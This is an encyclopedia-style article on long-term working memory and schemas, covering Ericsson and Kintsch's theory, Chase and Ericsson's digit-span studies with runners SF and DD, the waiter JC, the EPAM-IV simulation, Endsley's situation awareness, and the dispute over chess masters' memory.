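# Long-term working memory and schemas: how experts grasp and recover a situation quickly, and whether operators could do so for robots with learned policies

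## How experts are thought to hold a situation in memory

Long-term working memory is a theory in cognitive psychology about how skilled people keep large amounts of task information within reach while they work. K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch published it in *Psychological Review* in 1995. In laboratory tests, people hold only a handful of items in mind and lose them within seconds when distracted. Yet a chess master can follow a long game, a programmer can remember the layout of a large program, and either can take a phone call and then continue. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that these people store much of this information in ordinary long-term memory, and that practice has taught them to store it quickly and find it again.

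The paper became a standard reference in research on expertise. Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, reports 1,037 citations by December 2018 but found little recent work updating the theory. Delaney has published with Ericsson and writes as a sympathetic critic.

### A small memory and large tasks

Working memory is the information a person can hold and use at a given moment during a task. Adding 47 and 38 mentally, for example, requires remembering the carried ten. Hart et al. (2024), in *Towards theoretically understanding how long term memory semantics*, describe working memory as a limited-capacity system that maintains and processes information at the same time, over periods of seconds. They say its limit is usually assumed to be around three to five chunks.

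A chunk is a familiar group of elements that a person recognises and remembers as one unit. The digits 1-9-4-5 make one chunk for anyone who knows when the Second World War ended. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* gives the example of children who, as they get better with numbers, hold six digits as two groups of three instead of separately. Chunking lets people hold more in short-term memory, but they can still hold only a few chunks, and these fade. *Surviving task interruptions* (Oulasvirta and Saariluoma, 2006) reports that memory theorists commonly assume a short-term trace vanishes completely in about 30 seconds if the person cannot rehearse it, that is, repeat it silently. A demanding interruption prevents this rehearsal.

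Long-term memory is the lasting store of knowledge and past events, and it has no known practical size limit. For decades most theorists thought it useless as a workspace because storing information there seemed too slow and retrieving it too unreliable. Gobet (2000), in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, writes that the leading theory of chess skill put the time to learn one new chunk at about eight seconds. Delaney cites a 1980 textbook that described learners who had forgotten half of a list of paired items after 48 seconds. He considers this evidence weak because the experimenters used single items or unrelated pairs, which make up very little of anyone's work.

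Experts do better than these figures predict. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma list fields in which experts recall material from their own domain far better than novices do, including chess, bridge, music, programming, electronics, map reading and taxi driving. Interference also harms experts' recall less. Blindfold chess players, who may keep up to ten games in mind without seeing a board, do worse if they perform another task that needs mental imagery at the same time, but not if they perform it afterwards. This is hard to explain if working memory empties in half a minute. *Functional cerebral reorganization* notes that, on the older view, an interfering task should wipe out working memory, but in several experiments with experts it did almost no damage.

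Interruptions do disrupt people's work. Resumption means returning to a task after an interruption, and researchers measure its speed, accuracy or both. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma cite one field study in which some workers did not return to their main task after 41% of interruptions, and another in which some office workers took 25 minutes on average to return. Neither number measures memory, since a worker may stay away to do something more urgent. The question is why the same kind of interruption makes one person lose track of a task and leaves another unaffected.

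### Schemas, cues and retrieval structures

A schema is general knowledge of how a kind of situation is structured and unfolds, into which a person can fit a new instance. Most adults have one for eating in a restaurant: they are shown to a table, choose from a menu, get their food and pay. In a new restaurant they need to take in only the particulars, such as which table is theirs and that the soup has run out. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* describes pupils using a schema to read word problems in mathematics. They quickly spot the cues that show which type of formula a problem needs, then look only for the numbers to put in it. A schema takes up a single place in working memory, as does a chunk, which is a particular group that the person has met before. Unlike a chunk, a schema has room for details that are new to the person.

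A person uses schemas to build a situation model, which is a mental representation of a particular situation. The restaurant schema may stay the same for years, but the situation model of tonight's dinner changes by the minute and includes details such as the wine that has not come yet.

A retrieval cue is anything that brings something else back from long-term memory, as when seeing a neighbour's face reminds you that you still have his ladder. A retrieval structure is a stable, practised set of such cues that a person uses to store new information and find it later. The classic example is the method of loci, also called the memory palace. To learn a shopping list, a man thinks of a familiar route through his house and imagines eggs on the doormat, candles on the coat hooks and rice in the sink. In the shop he retraces the route in his mind, and each place reminds him of its item. He can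 use the same route for next week's list. *2011 space odyssey* describes such a set of places as an artificial inner context to which the person ties the items. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, a systematic review, conjectures from the theory that the method may withstand interruptions, because users can revisit the places in order and continue from where they stopped.

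### The theory step by step

Ericsson and Kintsch describe thinking as a sequence of stable states, each the end product of lower-level processes. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of their paper, each state depends on the environment at that moment, the person's knowledge and beliefs, and the states that came before. The rest of the theory concerns what happens to these states. A programmer looking for a fault in billing software can serve as an illustration.

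1. She reads part of the code and reaches a conclusion: the total comes out wrong whenever a customer has no orders. This is a finished piece of thinking.
2. The conclusion makes sense to her and connects with much that she knows about such programs, so it enters long-term memory while she works. She makes no special effort to memorise it.
3. In her attention she keeps a few cues, say the name of the module and the fact that she is after a wrong total. The cues are links to this conclusion and to the others she has reached in the past hour, and through them she can call up any one as she needs it.
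4. The telephone rings. After half a minute of conversation the cues have gone from her attention, while the conclusions remain in long-term memory.
5. She hangs up and sees the module's name on her screen. As Oulasvirta and Saariluoma describe resumption, a person first re-establishes the task and her way of going about it, and then reaches the stored material that hangs on it.

Long-term working memory (LT-WM) is task information stored in long-term memory but kept quickly reachable through cues held in attention. In the wording of the 1995 paper, which Gobet quotes, memory skills allow the end products to be "kept directly accessible by means of retrieval cues in short-term memory". The short-term part of working memory stays as small as before, but it has to hold only the cues and whatever the person is thinking about at the moment. Delaney stresses that the theory does not add a new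 memory system, and that LT-WM depends on learned skills in using existing long-term memory.

Interruptions are a natural way to test long-term working memory against other accounts of the same abilities. Some theorists treat working memory as the part of long-term memory that is currently active. Ericsson and Kintsch object that once the activation fades, nothing distinguishes a half-finished train of thought from everything else the person knows. Hambrick describes how to test this by interrupting someone in the middle of a task and then letting them resume. If activation alone was holding the material, the person should have lost it, and if long-term memory was holding it, the right cues should bring it back. Gobet and Herbert Simon, a founder of the study of chess expertise, prefer a third account, in which the person keeps a small pointer to the interrupted task in the short-term part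 of working memory and refreshes it occasionally during the break. A demanding enough interruption should then destroy the pointer.

Researchers disagree about how well LT-WM protects information from interruption. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma call information stored there "virtually safeguarded". Delaney reports later studies in which long, attention-demanding interruptions made comprehension less accurate, at least in readers with low working-memory capacity. He also reports small but reliable losses among chess players. Delaney thinks the theory survives these findings because the surprise was always how much people retained. In a passage that Hambrick quotes, Ericsson and Kintsch claim only to have replaced the old constraints with new ones on how quickly a person can store information and how efficiently they can retrieve it. *Memory behavior requires knowledge structures, not memory stores*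 argues more radically that feats of trained memory should have led psychologists to abandon the fixed short-term store altogether. Ericsson and his colleagues kept it and explained how experts get around its limits.

### Filing under a cue and linking to what one knows

The theory describes two mechanisms for storing information in long-term memory so that a person can retrieve it, and they have different strengths.

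In the first, the person only files an item under a cue in a retrieval structure. People who calculate on an imagined abacus do this. They repeatedly replace the same few values, have no further use for the old ones, and rely on recency to find the current one. Hambrick notes that the theory predicts poor memory for the figures after the session, and that research supports this prediction. This kind of filing suits work in which new values replace old ones. However, Gobet notes that for the trained memorists on whom the idea rests, the structure takes extensive practice to build, typically serves one kind of material, and must be ready before the material arrives.

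In the second mechanism, the person links the new item to patterns and schemas already in long-term memory, or to other items in the same situation. Someone who follows athletics can link the digits 9-5-8 to Usain Bolt's 100-metre world record of 9.58 seconds, which makes them easy to recover later. In a medical example from Hambrick, people who hear the facts about a patient in random order later recall them grouped in medically meaningful categories, which shows that they fitted the facts into what they knew. Such links last longer than filing alone and distinguish the item from similar ones, but they depend entirely on what the person already knows.

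Most skilled work probably uses both mechanisms, in proportions that depend on the task. The students who trained themselves to repeat very long strings of digits used both. The two are harder to separate than this description suggests. Gobet objects that the 1995 paper never defines the patterns and schemas on which the second mechanism depends, an objection central to the dispute over chess memory.

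### Six conditions

Not every task allows this kind of storage. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma draw six conditions and characteristics from the literature on LT-WM and its predecessor, the skilled memory theory that Ericsson and William Chase developed in the early 1980s.

1. The person has practised the task consistently, and the practice has made demands on memory. Someone who picks commands from a menu on the screen gets less of this than someone who has to remember the commands. Chess looks like an exception, since the whole position is in view, but players must also imagine positions that are not on the board yet.
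2. Storage and retrieval speed up with practice, until long-term memory comes close to the speed of the short-term part of working memory.
3. The material means something to the person. In a well-known type of experiment, some people judge whether a word is in capitals and others judge whether it names an animal, and those who had to think about the meaning remember the words better afterwards. People can learn to store arbitrary material such as random digits, at the cost of much more time and deliberate practice.
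4. The person can organise the material into a hierarchy of cues, which requires that it have some regularity to begin with.
5. Storage happens as a by-product of doing the task. Hambrick reports that skilled people remember as much when a memory test takes them by surprise as when they expect it.
6. The skill stays within the domain or activity that the person practised. A chess master has a greatly expanded working memory at the chessboard, and "Otherwise, he is normal", as Hambrick puts it.

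One result raises a problem for the second condition. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma cite an experiment in which people's memory withstood interruption, as LT-WM does, after only six trials with the items in a fixed order. If six trials can be enough, then either simple tasks require very little skill, or something other than expertise protected those people's memory. So remembering a task after an interruption does not by itself show that a person has expert LT-WM.

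Together, these conditions imply that the harm from an interruption should depend on whether a person can store information as fast as the task delivers it, and much less on how much the person has in mind. Blindfold chess fits this, since stronger players keep track of more games than weaker ones and still forget less when interrupted. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma suggest that the same person may be little affected by an interruption in one part of a task and more vulnerable in another. For example, some scientists know the method sections of papers well enough to take them in quickly, but the conclusions are new every time, so an interruption should do more harm while they read the conclusions.

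Even well-stored information needs the right cue to be recalled. Experienced people learn to anticipate what they will need to recall and link it to suitable cues, but the cues around them while they work may be gone when they return. For example, a reader may remember that a passage was at the top of a left-hand page, which is a useful cue in the printed book but not on a phone.

### Situation awareness

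Also in 1995, the American engineer Mica Endsley published a theory of situation awareness in the journal *Human Factors*. She was interested in pilots and others who act in changing surroundings. She defined situation awareness as perceiving the elements of a situation (level 1), understanding them (level 2), and projecting what comes next (level 3). For example, a sailor sees a dark patch spreading over the water upwind and other boats heeling (level 1), understands that a gust is coming (level 2), and expects it to reach his boat in about ten seconds (level 3). Understanding depends on what a person perceives, but expectations also guide where he looks, and Endsley does not treat the levels as a strict sequence.

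In her account, attention and working memory are the bottleneck, especially for beginners and in unfamiliar situations, and schemas are the main way around it. An experienced person matches a few critical cues in the scene to a schema in long-term memory. The schema then supplies much of the understanding and projection ready-made, along with default assumptions about things the person has not checked. This is fast and usually right. But an expert can match the scene to the wrong schema and for a while read each new sign as confirmation, an error that a beginner's laborious reasoning might avoid.

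Ericsson and Kintsch describe a schema as something a person ties new information to in order to retrieve it later, whereas for Endsley it is a way to recognize what kind of situation one is in.

### Recalling a situation and recognising it afresh

Someone who returns to a situation and grasps it within seconds may be recalling what he stored before the break, or recognising the situation afresh from what is now in view. The difference between the two theories matters here because both can explain such a quick recovery. The distinction between recall and recognition is this reference's own; neither Ericsson and Kintsch nor Endsley draws it in these words.

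Suppose a cook leaves the stove to sign for a parcel. When she comes back, she sees a pot simmering, onion skins on the board and an open tin of tomatoes, and recognizes at once that this is a tomato sauce about half done. Any competent cook who walked in could recognize it just as well, because recognition requires a schema that fits and a scene that shows what matters. But she can't see whether the salt is already in, so she must recall it or taste the sauce. Recall gives her what the scene does not show, including what she did, what she meant to do next and why. It requires that she stored the information before she was interrupted and that some cue now retrieves it.

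Recall and recognition also fail differently. If the cook's husband turned down the heat while she was at the door, recall alone gives her an outdated picture, and recognition gives her the current one only if she looks at the dial. In practice people use both, and the same object can support both. Any cook can see from the open tin what is in the pot, and it also reminds this cook that she meant to add a second tin.

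An experimenter can test in three ways whether an expert recovers a situation from stored memory or by reading the scene afresh. One is to remove the scene and question the expert, who then has only recall to rely on. Another is to change something during the break and see whether the expert answers with the old state or the new one. The third is to compare the expert with an equally skilled newcomer who has not seen the situation before, measuring the speed and accuracy of both with the scene in view. If the newcomer does as well, stored memory of the situation is not needed to explain the expert's recovery, however quick it was.

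## Runners and a waiter who trained their memory

The idea that people can learn to keep current work in long-term memory came largely from one long experiment on repeating digits. Chase and Ericsson, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know whether practice lengthens a person's digit span, the longest row of random digits they can repeat correctly about half of the time after hearing it once. Most adults manage about seven. In 1929 Martin and Fernberger had trained two students to reach 14 digits in about 50 hours but did not explain how they improved. Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that he and Chase set out to redo that study and observe how the improvement came about. They recruited Steve Faloon, a typical undergraduate, who appears in their papers as SF.

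### From seven digits to eighty

In Chase and Ericsson's *Skilled Memory* (1980), an experimenter read rows of random digits to SF at one digit per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next row was one digit longer if he was correct and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. After each row he told the experimenters what had gone through his mind, and at the end of each hour-long session he recalled as much of it as he could. They paid him by the hour, and he came two to five days a week for about two years.

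For four days SF repeated the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his span jumped past ten, and he reported for the first time that he was hearing some of the digits as running times. He was a very good long-distance runner, and 3492 sounded to him like 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Over the next months he extended the code to groups that could not be times. For example, 896 would have 96 seconds in it, so he coded it as the age of a very old man, 89.6 years. After about 100 sessions he could code 95% of what he heard, and after 200 hours virtually everything.

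His average span rose from 7 digits to about 80 in more than 250 hours of laboratory work. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reports a best performance of 82 digits over 264 sessions. The highest spans reported until then were around 20 digits, mostly from people who did mental arithmetic for show or for a living.

SF's memory and intelligence were average for a student, but one man with a span of 80 might still have had a rare gift. In February 1980 Chase and Ericsson therefore began teaching SF's system to a second runner, DD. He picked it up easily and adapted it to the races he knew best. After about 75 hours he was slightly ahead of SF at the same stage, and in 286 sessions he reached a best of 68 digits. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two young adults with average spans who followed a course based on Chase and Ericsson's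 theory. They learned to reproduce 80 to 90 digits, at speeds from one digit every ten seconds to one every second. These are very few people, and anyone who stays with such a task for hundreds of hours is unusually patient, but the skill can be taught, and people can learn it without starting with an unusual memory.

### One row of digits, in and out

Suppose SF is about to hear 19 digits. Before the first one, he decides to divide them into two groups of four, two groups of three, and five digits at the end that he will just repeat to himself. He adopted this layout on day 32. The row below is invented, but the ways of coding it are SF's, some of them from later in his training.

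| Place in the row | Digits | What SF makes of them |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, first group | 3492 | 3:49.2, a mile close to the world record |
| First pair, second group | 1943 | a year near the end of the Second World War |
| Second pair, first group | 896 | a man aged 89.6 |
| Second pair, second group | 820 | 8:20 for two miles |
| End of the row | 51704 | no code; he repeats them silently |

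From the digits 3 and 4, he already guesses that he is probably hearing a running time. With the 9, he recognizes a mile time near the record, and he places the final 2 just above the full second. He briefly has the digits, their meaning and their place in the row in mind together, and Chase and Ericsson think that attending to all three at once binds them into a single memory. When the experimenters stopped SF at random points and asked what he was thinking about, he was usually still coding the previous group, four to seven seconds behind the voice reading the digits.

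When the row ended, SF spent between 30 seconds and two minutes going back over it in reverse, beginning with the last cluster of groups, and then started from the beginning. In Chase and Ericsson's account, he then recalls the digits by working down the hierarchy. He thinks of the first pair of groups, then of the first group within it. That position reminds him of the near-record mile, which reminds him of 3492. The next position reminds him of the war, which reminds him of 1943. He moves to the second pair and remembers the old man, then the two-mile race. He says the last five digits straight from rehearsal.

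The code alone is not enough to rebuild the digits. DD's category for good college mile times covered everything from 4:03 to 4:12, a hundred possible times when counted in tenths of a second. Chase and Ericsson conclude that the digits themselves must also leave a trace in long-term memory, and that the meaning narrows the search until only one trace fits. The runners noticed extra details to tell similar times apart. DD, for example, coded 4054 as a good college time whose last digit was the same as its first.

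SF needed 22 groups to recall 80 digits, but he could rarely keep more than three or four groups in order at one level. He therefore sorted groups into larger groups and, from day 109, sorted those into clusters. He added each level after his digit span had stopped growing for a while. The hierarchy meant he only had to choose among a few branches at a time, so he could recall a long row of digits with a very small short-term store.

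### Three principles and the evidence for them

Chase and Ericsson drew three principles from this work and called the result skilled memory theory, the forerunner of LT-WM.

1. Meaningful encoding: experts attach new information to knowledge they already have.
2. Retrieval structure: they file it under a set of cues that they have organised beforehand.
3. Speed-up: with practice, storing and finding become faster.

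The evidence for meaningful encoding is the best of the three, because the experimenters worked out SF's code and then tested it with rows chosen to hinder or help it. On day 42 they read him rows from which they had removed every running time and every easy pattern. His average fell from 15.9 digits to 12.7, and on the first rows of the session he was almost back to his level as a beginner. He recovered part of his performance by converting other digits into times. For example, 564 cannot be a time, so he stored it as 6:04 and remembered that he had converted it. Five days later they read him rows made up entirely of running times, and his average rose from 15.3 to 19.5. A computer simulation of his coding rules also predicted how he would code a row about 90% of the time.

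Several tests indicate that SF stored the groups in long-term memory. When he began practicing, he remembered almost nothing of a session an hour later, as is normal. After two years of practice, he could recall more than 90% of it. In another experiment, he recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a row and repeating it. He forgot only the last group, which he had been saying to himself. Copying or mentally rotating shapes for 20 seconds did not affect his recall.

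Distraction did very little once SF had coded a group of digits, but it could do serious damage in the few seconds before that. When an experimenter read out a random letter in the gap after each group and SF had to repeat it immediately, his span dropped by 35%, from 31.6 digits to 20.5. Saying "hya" after every digit did no harm, although it meant three to four times as much talking. Chase and Ericsson infer that repeating the letter forced him to use the brief store of sounds that held the newest digits until he coded them.

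The most telling case for the retrieval structure is a woman who never had one. She practised separately for about 100 hours and invented excellent codes from dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 in the afternoon. She improved as fast as SF up to about 18 digits, stayed there for several weeks and eventually gave up. She grouped the digits in whatever way occurred to her, so she had no set places to attach her codes to and had to keep their order in short-term memory, which holds about four codes. A comparison between two or three people cannot rule out other differences, such as motivation, but she stopped at the level the theory would predict.

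SF's speech also fits. He said each group quickly, paused for about two seconds between groups, and let his voice fall at the end of a larger cluster. In another test he heard 30 digits, saw one group from the row, and had to name the group before or after it. This took him 4.4 seconds on average when both groups were in the same cluster and 10.1 seconds when they were in neighbouring clusters. Pointing to a group's place on a diagram took only about 1.2 seconds, because he could go directly from the digits to their place but had to search for the digits when given a place.

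Chase and Ericsson admit that the evidence for speed-up is thinner. They needed this third principle because SF's codes and hierarchy were essentially complete after 100 hours, yet his span kept growing for another 150. When he set the pace himself, his pauses between groups became much shorter over two years, eventually falling below one second, and longer rows nearly stopped requiring longer pauses per group. DD's figures were less clear. At three digits per second, SF could not code at all early in training and recalled only eight or nine digits. After 250 hours, both men could code a group or two at that speed and recall about 11. They had become faster, but tripling the pace still removed most of the span they had gained. The evidence on retrieval is less favourable to the theory, because unskilled people who had studied a table of 50 digits for long enough could recall parts of it almost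 as fast as the memorists.

### Letters, names and earlier rows

Three months of practice with digits did not improve SF's memory for letters. His span for random consonants was about six, and DD's letter span did not improve either. If training had enlarged a general memory store, their memory for letters should have improved too. Chase and Ericsson add that the two men had not practised much with letters.

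The failure may be due more to the code than to the places. SF once stored 14 names in his hierarchy and recalled them perfectly, and names already mean something without a code. Delaney describes a similar case in the memorist Rajan, who had a highly trained memory for digits. When experimenters gave him lists made from ten arbitrary symbols such as @ and #, he first had to practise turning the symbols into digits. Once he could do that quickly, he could use his old skill again, and he reached 26 symbols after eight sessions. The trained structure seems to be reusable for material that a person can translate into something familiar quickly enough, but it does not seem to improve memory in general.

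Because they reused the same places, both runners made more errors as a session went on and needed longer to rehearse before answering. Sometimes they gave a group from the previous row in the same position in the current one. Yet when they recalled the whole session afterwards, they did best on the late rows, which had been the hardest to repeat at first. Chase and Ericsson take this to mean that the groups were still in memory but the links between places and groups had become confused. Part of the loss must have been of another kind, because recall of the early rows had weakened too.

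A new row of digits does not simply overwrite the last one, though Chase and Ericsson considered this possible in their 1980 report. They later read DD two rows of 36 digits and asked for the second row before the first. In two out of three attempts he recalled the older row with a single error, and in the third he lost about 30% of it. DD must have used something besides position to tell the rows apart. Chase and Ericsson suggest that each memory also includes a record of its context, such as the trial on which it was formed. The runners also compared new groups of digits with earlier ones. When DD heard 4054 after an earlier 4062, he would note that the new runner was faster. SF reported being reminded of an earlier group in this way about 17% of the time.

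### A waiter's orders

Ericsson and Polson studied JC, a waiter who could remember up to 17 menu orders without writing anything down. Chase and Ericsson report the work at an early stage. In the laboratory, photographs of faces stood in for the guests. JC pointed to a face, and an experimenter read out that person's order: one of eight meat dishes, cooked to one of five degrees of doneness, with one of three starches and one of five salad dressings. A computer picked each order at random from the 600 possible combinations, for tables of three, five or eight. JC complained that this was harder than real work, where people keep ordering the same few combinations. He made few errors, if any.

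He heard the orders guest by guest but split each one up as it came in, adding every item to a list for its category, with no more than four items to a list. He looked for a word in the first letters of the dressings, so that blue cheese, oil and vinegar, oil and vinegar, and thousand island became B-O-O-T. For the meat he looked for patterns on the scale from rare to well done. When he repeated the orders of a table of five or eight, he gave all the dressings first and then the entrées, temperatures and starches. Similar orders are easy to confuse when a waiter remembers them guest by guest, but similar items on one list form a pattern that helps him remember them.

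JC's lists suggest that the order in which he hears the items should not matter much. Ericsson and Kintsch reported in 1995, in a sentence Gobet quotes, that when JC heard the items in scrambled order, he still recalled all of them, arranged in his usual way. They counted this among the strongest evidence for retrieval structures, because the organisation in his answers could not have come from what he heard. Gobet disputes the same claim for chess players and doctors but finds the evidence from menu orders good.

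Like the runners, JC became faster with practice, which was surprising given his years of experience. Chase and Ericsson point out that guests order slowly, so he had never had a reason to hurry. He too had trouble with old material. After the third session he could still recall 88% of the dressings from the most recent set of tables, but only 25% from the set before it. Forgetting an order hardly matters in a restaurant once the food has been served.

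### A program that does what DD does

In 1995 Herbert Simon and two colleagues published EPAM-IV, a computer program that simulates DD. EPAM stands for Elementary Perceiver and Memoriser, and earlier versions dated back about three decades. The program has a short-term memory with separate parts for sounds and images, a long-term memory, and a discrimination net, which is a branching series of tests that matches an incoming pattern to one the program already knows. In Delaney's example, the digits 4 and 6 may lead the net to a ten-mile time of 46 minutes and some seconds, and a following 4 narrows this to 46 minutes and forty-odd seconds.

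The program then attaches the pattern to a slot in its retrieval structure. Each slot accepts only one type of item, so a slot for a digit cannot hold a fruit. Ericsson and Kintsch's retrieval structure, by contrast, consists only of cues and has no slots.

Every operation in the program takes a set amount of time. According to Gobet, it takes 10 milliseconds to move past one node of the net and 200 to attach an item to the retrieval structure. At these rates, the program would take 300 milliseconds to recognise and attach a group that had to pass ten nodes, while an experimenter needs four seconds to read out four digits. At the older chess theory's rate of eight seconds per chunk, SF's 22 groups would have taken almost three minutes, but he heard all 80 digits in 80 seconds.

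These figures make the program easier to prove wrong than a theory in words. Almost any falling curve would fit the claim that storage "speeds up with practice". To make the program run, the programmers had to specify each step, its order and its duration. They could then give it the same rows as DD and compare its study times, recall times and mistakes with his. Delaney calls the program's quantitative predictions impressive and concedes that LT-WM, a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes unclear, has nothing comparable.

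The program also differs from Ericsson and Kintsch's account on the third principle. They hold that storage and retrieval themselves become faster with skill. In the program, basic operations take the same time at every level of skill, so any improvement has to come from what the person has learned, such as more patterns or a better structure. The runners' shrinking pauses fit both views, since a person who knows more patterns would also pause less. The program's good match with DD doesn't establish how other experts remember, because Simon and his colleagues designed it around his skill and some of its time values are estimates.

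### Knowing what is coming

SF and DD only had to recall the digits. Chase and Ericsson also studied a mental calculator, AB, who had to use what he stored. To square 3,456, he first multiplied 3,000 by 3,912, which gives 11,736,000, and had to remember this result while he squared 456. He turned the 736 into consonants and the consonants into the words "key mug". Most of the numbers he needed at any moment came from the step just before, and he used such mnemonics only for results he needed later. He could plan this because he followed the same procedure every time and knew which result he would need again.

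The two runners could plan even more. They knew that they would hear only digits, at one per second, and that the next row would be one digit longer or shorter than the last. SF decided how to group the digits before each row and tried always to keep to that grouping. Both runners also came to the laboratory only to memorize digits and had hundreds of hours to invent a system for it, whereas a chess player who glances at a position is trying to find a good move. Gobet argues that general-purpose retrieval structures like the runners' exist only where people deliberately set out to improve their memory.

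## Chess masters and the dispute over what they store

LT-WM theory claims that skilled work builds retrieval structures as a by-product, so chess masters should have one even though few chess players practise memorising positions. Ericsson and Kintsch wrote that research on chess offers "some of the most compelling evidence for LT-WM". Gobet reviewed the same research and concluded that masters have nothing like the fixed places in which SF stored his digits.

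### Five seconds at the board

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study of how chess players of different strengths choose a move. He had them think aloud and found, to his surprise, that the stronger players examined better moves but did not examine more of them or look further ahead. De Groot suspected that they grasped what mattered in a position almost at once. To test this, he showed players a position from a master game for 2 to 15 seconds, took it away and asked them to rebuild it on another board. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), the grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after two to five seconds, and the weakest player, a good amateur, barely 50%.

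Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at real positions with 24 to 26 pieces. The master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon moved the pieces to random squares, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master did no better than the others. His better memory evidently extended only to positions that made sense to him.

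De Groot's best players had placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces, while this master placed 16. The master complained that some positions looked unreasonable and others came from the middle of an exchange. Chase and Simon therefore tried nine quieter positions, and the three players scored 81%, 49% and 33%. The master recognised four of the nine as games he knew, always within the first second, but he recalled these hardly better than the rest (83% against 79%). Remembering particular games therefore does not explain his score.

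### Chunking theory

Chase and Simon timed players to find out in what units they remembered a position. In one task, players copied a position that they could look at as often as they liked. A player usually placed several pieces after one glance, less than two seconds apart, and took longer when looking again. Players who rebuilt a position from memory also placed pieces in quick bursts, with pauses of more than two seconds in between. The pieces in a burst tended to defend each other, stand on neighbouring squares and share a colour, or form a row of pawns. Pieces placed on either side of a pause shared most of these relations about as often as they would by chance.

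Chase and Simon took each burst to be one chunk. If a master remembers 20 pieces and has room for about five chunks in short-term memory, each chunk must hold four or five pieces. The master already has the patterns in long-term memory from years of play. During the five seconds he only recognises each pattern and keeps a label for it, which he later uses to recall the whole group.

Their chunking theory uses a discrimination net, a branching series of tests, like the one in the program that simulated DD's digit memory. It assumes that both masters and beginners can hold about seven chunks in short-term memory and need about eight seconds to learn a new one. In the theory, masters differ from beginners in the number of patterns they know. Simon and a colleague wrote a program along these lines, which recalled more than good amateurs but less than masters. From its results they estimated that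 a grandmaster knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, about as many as the words a competent speaker knows. Each pattern also brings plausible moves to mind, which would explain why de Groot's masters found good moves without searching more.

Gobet, who defends a revised version of this theory, grants that it has two weak points. Players seem to get positions into long-term memory much faster than eight seconds per chunk would allow. Seven labels also seem too few for a player who is working through several lines of play and has to remember where each one led.

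The evidence for the first point comes mainly from Neil Charness. In 1976 he made players wait 30 seconds between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and in some conditions he gave them another task during the wait. If a player had only a few labels in short-term memory, half a minute of other work should have erased them. Players took longer to place the first piece, but their recall fell by only 6 to 8%, which is two pieces at most on a board of 25. Even looking for the best move in a different position did not reduce recall significantly. In the same year Frey and Adesman showed players two positions for eight seconds each, made them count backwards aloud for up to 30 seconds, and only then told them which one to rebuild. Their recall was only slightly worse than that of people who had seen a single board.

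Chunking theory might explain how masters remember a position through a distraction if their chunks are large enough. Gobet reports that he and Simon later found chunks of up to 15 pieces among masters, and a player might retain the label for one chunk of that size. But a group of 15 pieces seldom recurs exactly, so a master would need an implausibly large stock of such groups to recognise one in most positions.

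### A board in the mind

Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that skilled players use a mental chessboard as a retrieval structure. Its 64 squares, arranged in a hierarchy, hold pieces much as SF's structure held groups of digits. The player links each piece to its square and to the other pieces, and can also link the position to patterns and schemas in long-term memory. Because the whole position is then in long-term memory, a distraction does little damage, and the player can try out moves on the mental board when planning.

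Ericsson and Oliver presented the most direct evidence at a conference in 1984. Their only subject, a strong player below master level, followed a 40-move game without seeing a board, taking about two seconds per move. The experimenters then named squares in random order and asked him what stood on each. He was right more than 95% of the time and took about two seconds per answer, compared with one second when he could see the board.

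He also memorised two positions from diagrams. When the experimenters asked about all the squares of one board and then all the squares of the other, he came down to about one second per answer. When they switched at random between the boards, he needed 2.4 seconds. Ericsson and Staszewski concluded that he had a single mental board and could load only one position at a time. Gobet replies that a player with two separate structures would also lose time in switching. The experimenters might have been able to distinguish these explanations by testing random positions, but they did not. The subject was also unusual because he played nearly as well blindfold as with a board.

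Ericsson and Kintsch note that blindfold players' resistance to a later distraction also fits LT-WM. But the experimenters read out the moves at least two seconds apart, and Gobet points out that older theories also allow some storage in long-term memory at that pace.

### Testing the mental board

Suppose first that masters really do store a position square by square. A master can recall nearly all of a 25-piece position after five seconds, so each piece gets

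5 seconds ÷ 25 pieces = 0.2 seconds, or 200 milliseconds.

In every other skill that Ericsson and Kintsch discuss, the expert has at least a second for each digit or dish. The problem is worse when chess players see the board more briefly. Gobet and Simon's masters placed about 70% of 26 pieces after seeing the board for one second, which is 18 pieces at about 55 milliseconds each. This calculation assumes that players store pieces one after another. Ericsson and Kintsch never mention storing several at once, and they compare the chess structure with SF's, which he filled one group at a time.

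Random positions allow a cleaner test, because a mental board should hold a piece on any square, whether or not the arrangement makes sense. After a brief view of a random position, masters recall on average 5.5 pieces out of 25, and the weakest players recall 2.6. Recall of random positions therefore does improve with skill, but Chase and Simon's three players were too few to show it. Even with a full minute, masters get only about 17 of 26 pieces right.

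Pertti Saariluoma read random chess positions aloud to masters at one piece every two seconds, and they recalled about 15 of the 25 pieces. Ericsson and Kintsch cited this experiment as strong evidence for the mental board, and they predicted perfect recall if the pieces were read slowly enough. But if two seconds per piece is too fast for the mental board, it cannot explain how a master takes in a real position at 200 milliseconds per piece. SF and DD, by contrast, coded random digits at one per second.

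In another experiment, Saariluoma dictated games at two seconds per move. After 15 moves by each side, masters could place more than 90% of the pieces, whether the moves came from a real game or were random but legal. When the random moves could break the rules, masters placed only around 20%, barely more than weak players. Illegal moves change a mental board in the same way as legal ones, so the mental board doesn't explain the drop. Saariluoma's explanation is that random legal moves lead only slowly away from the familiar starting position, while illegal ones soon scatter the pieces and leave few chunks to recognise. This fits his results after 25 moves, when recall of random legal games had dropped to 60% but recall of real games was still close to 90%.

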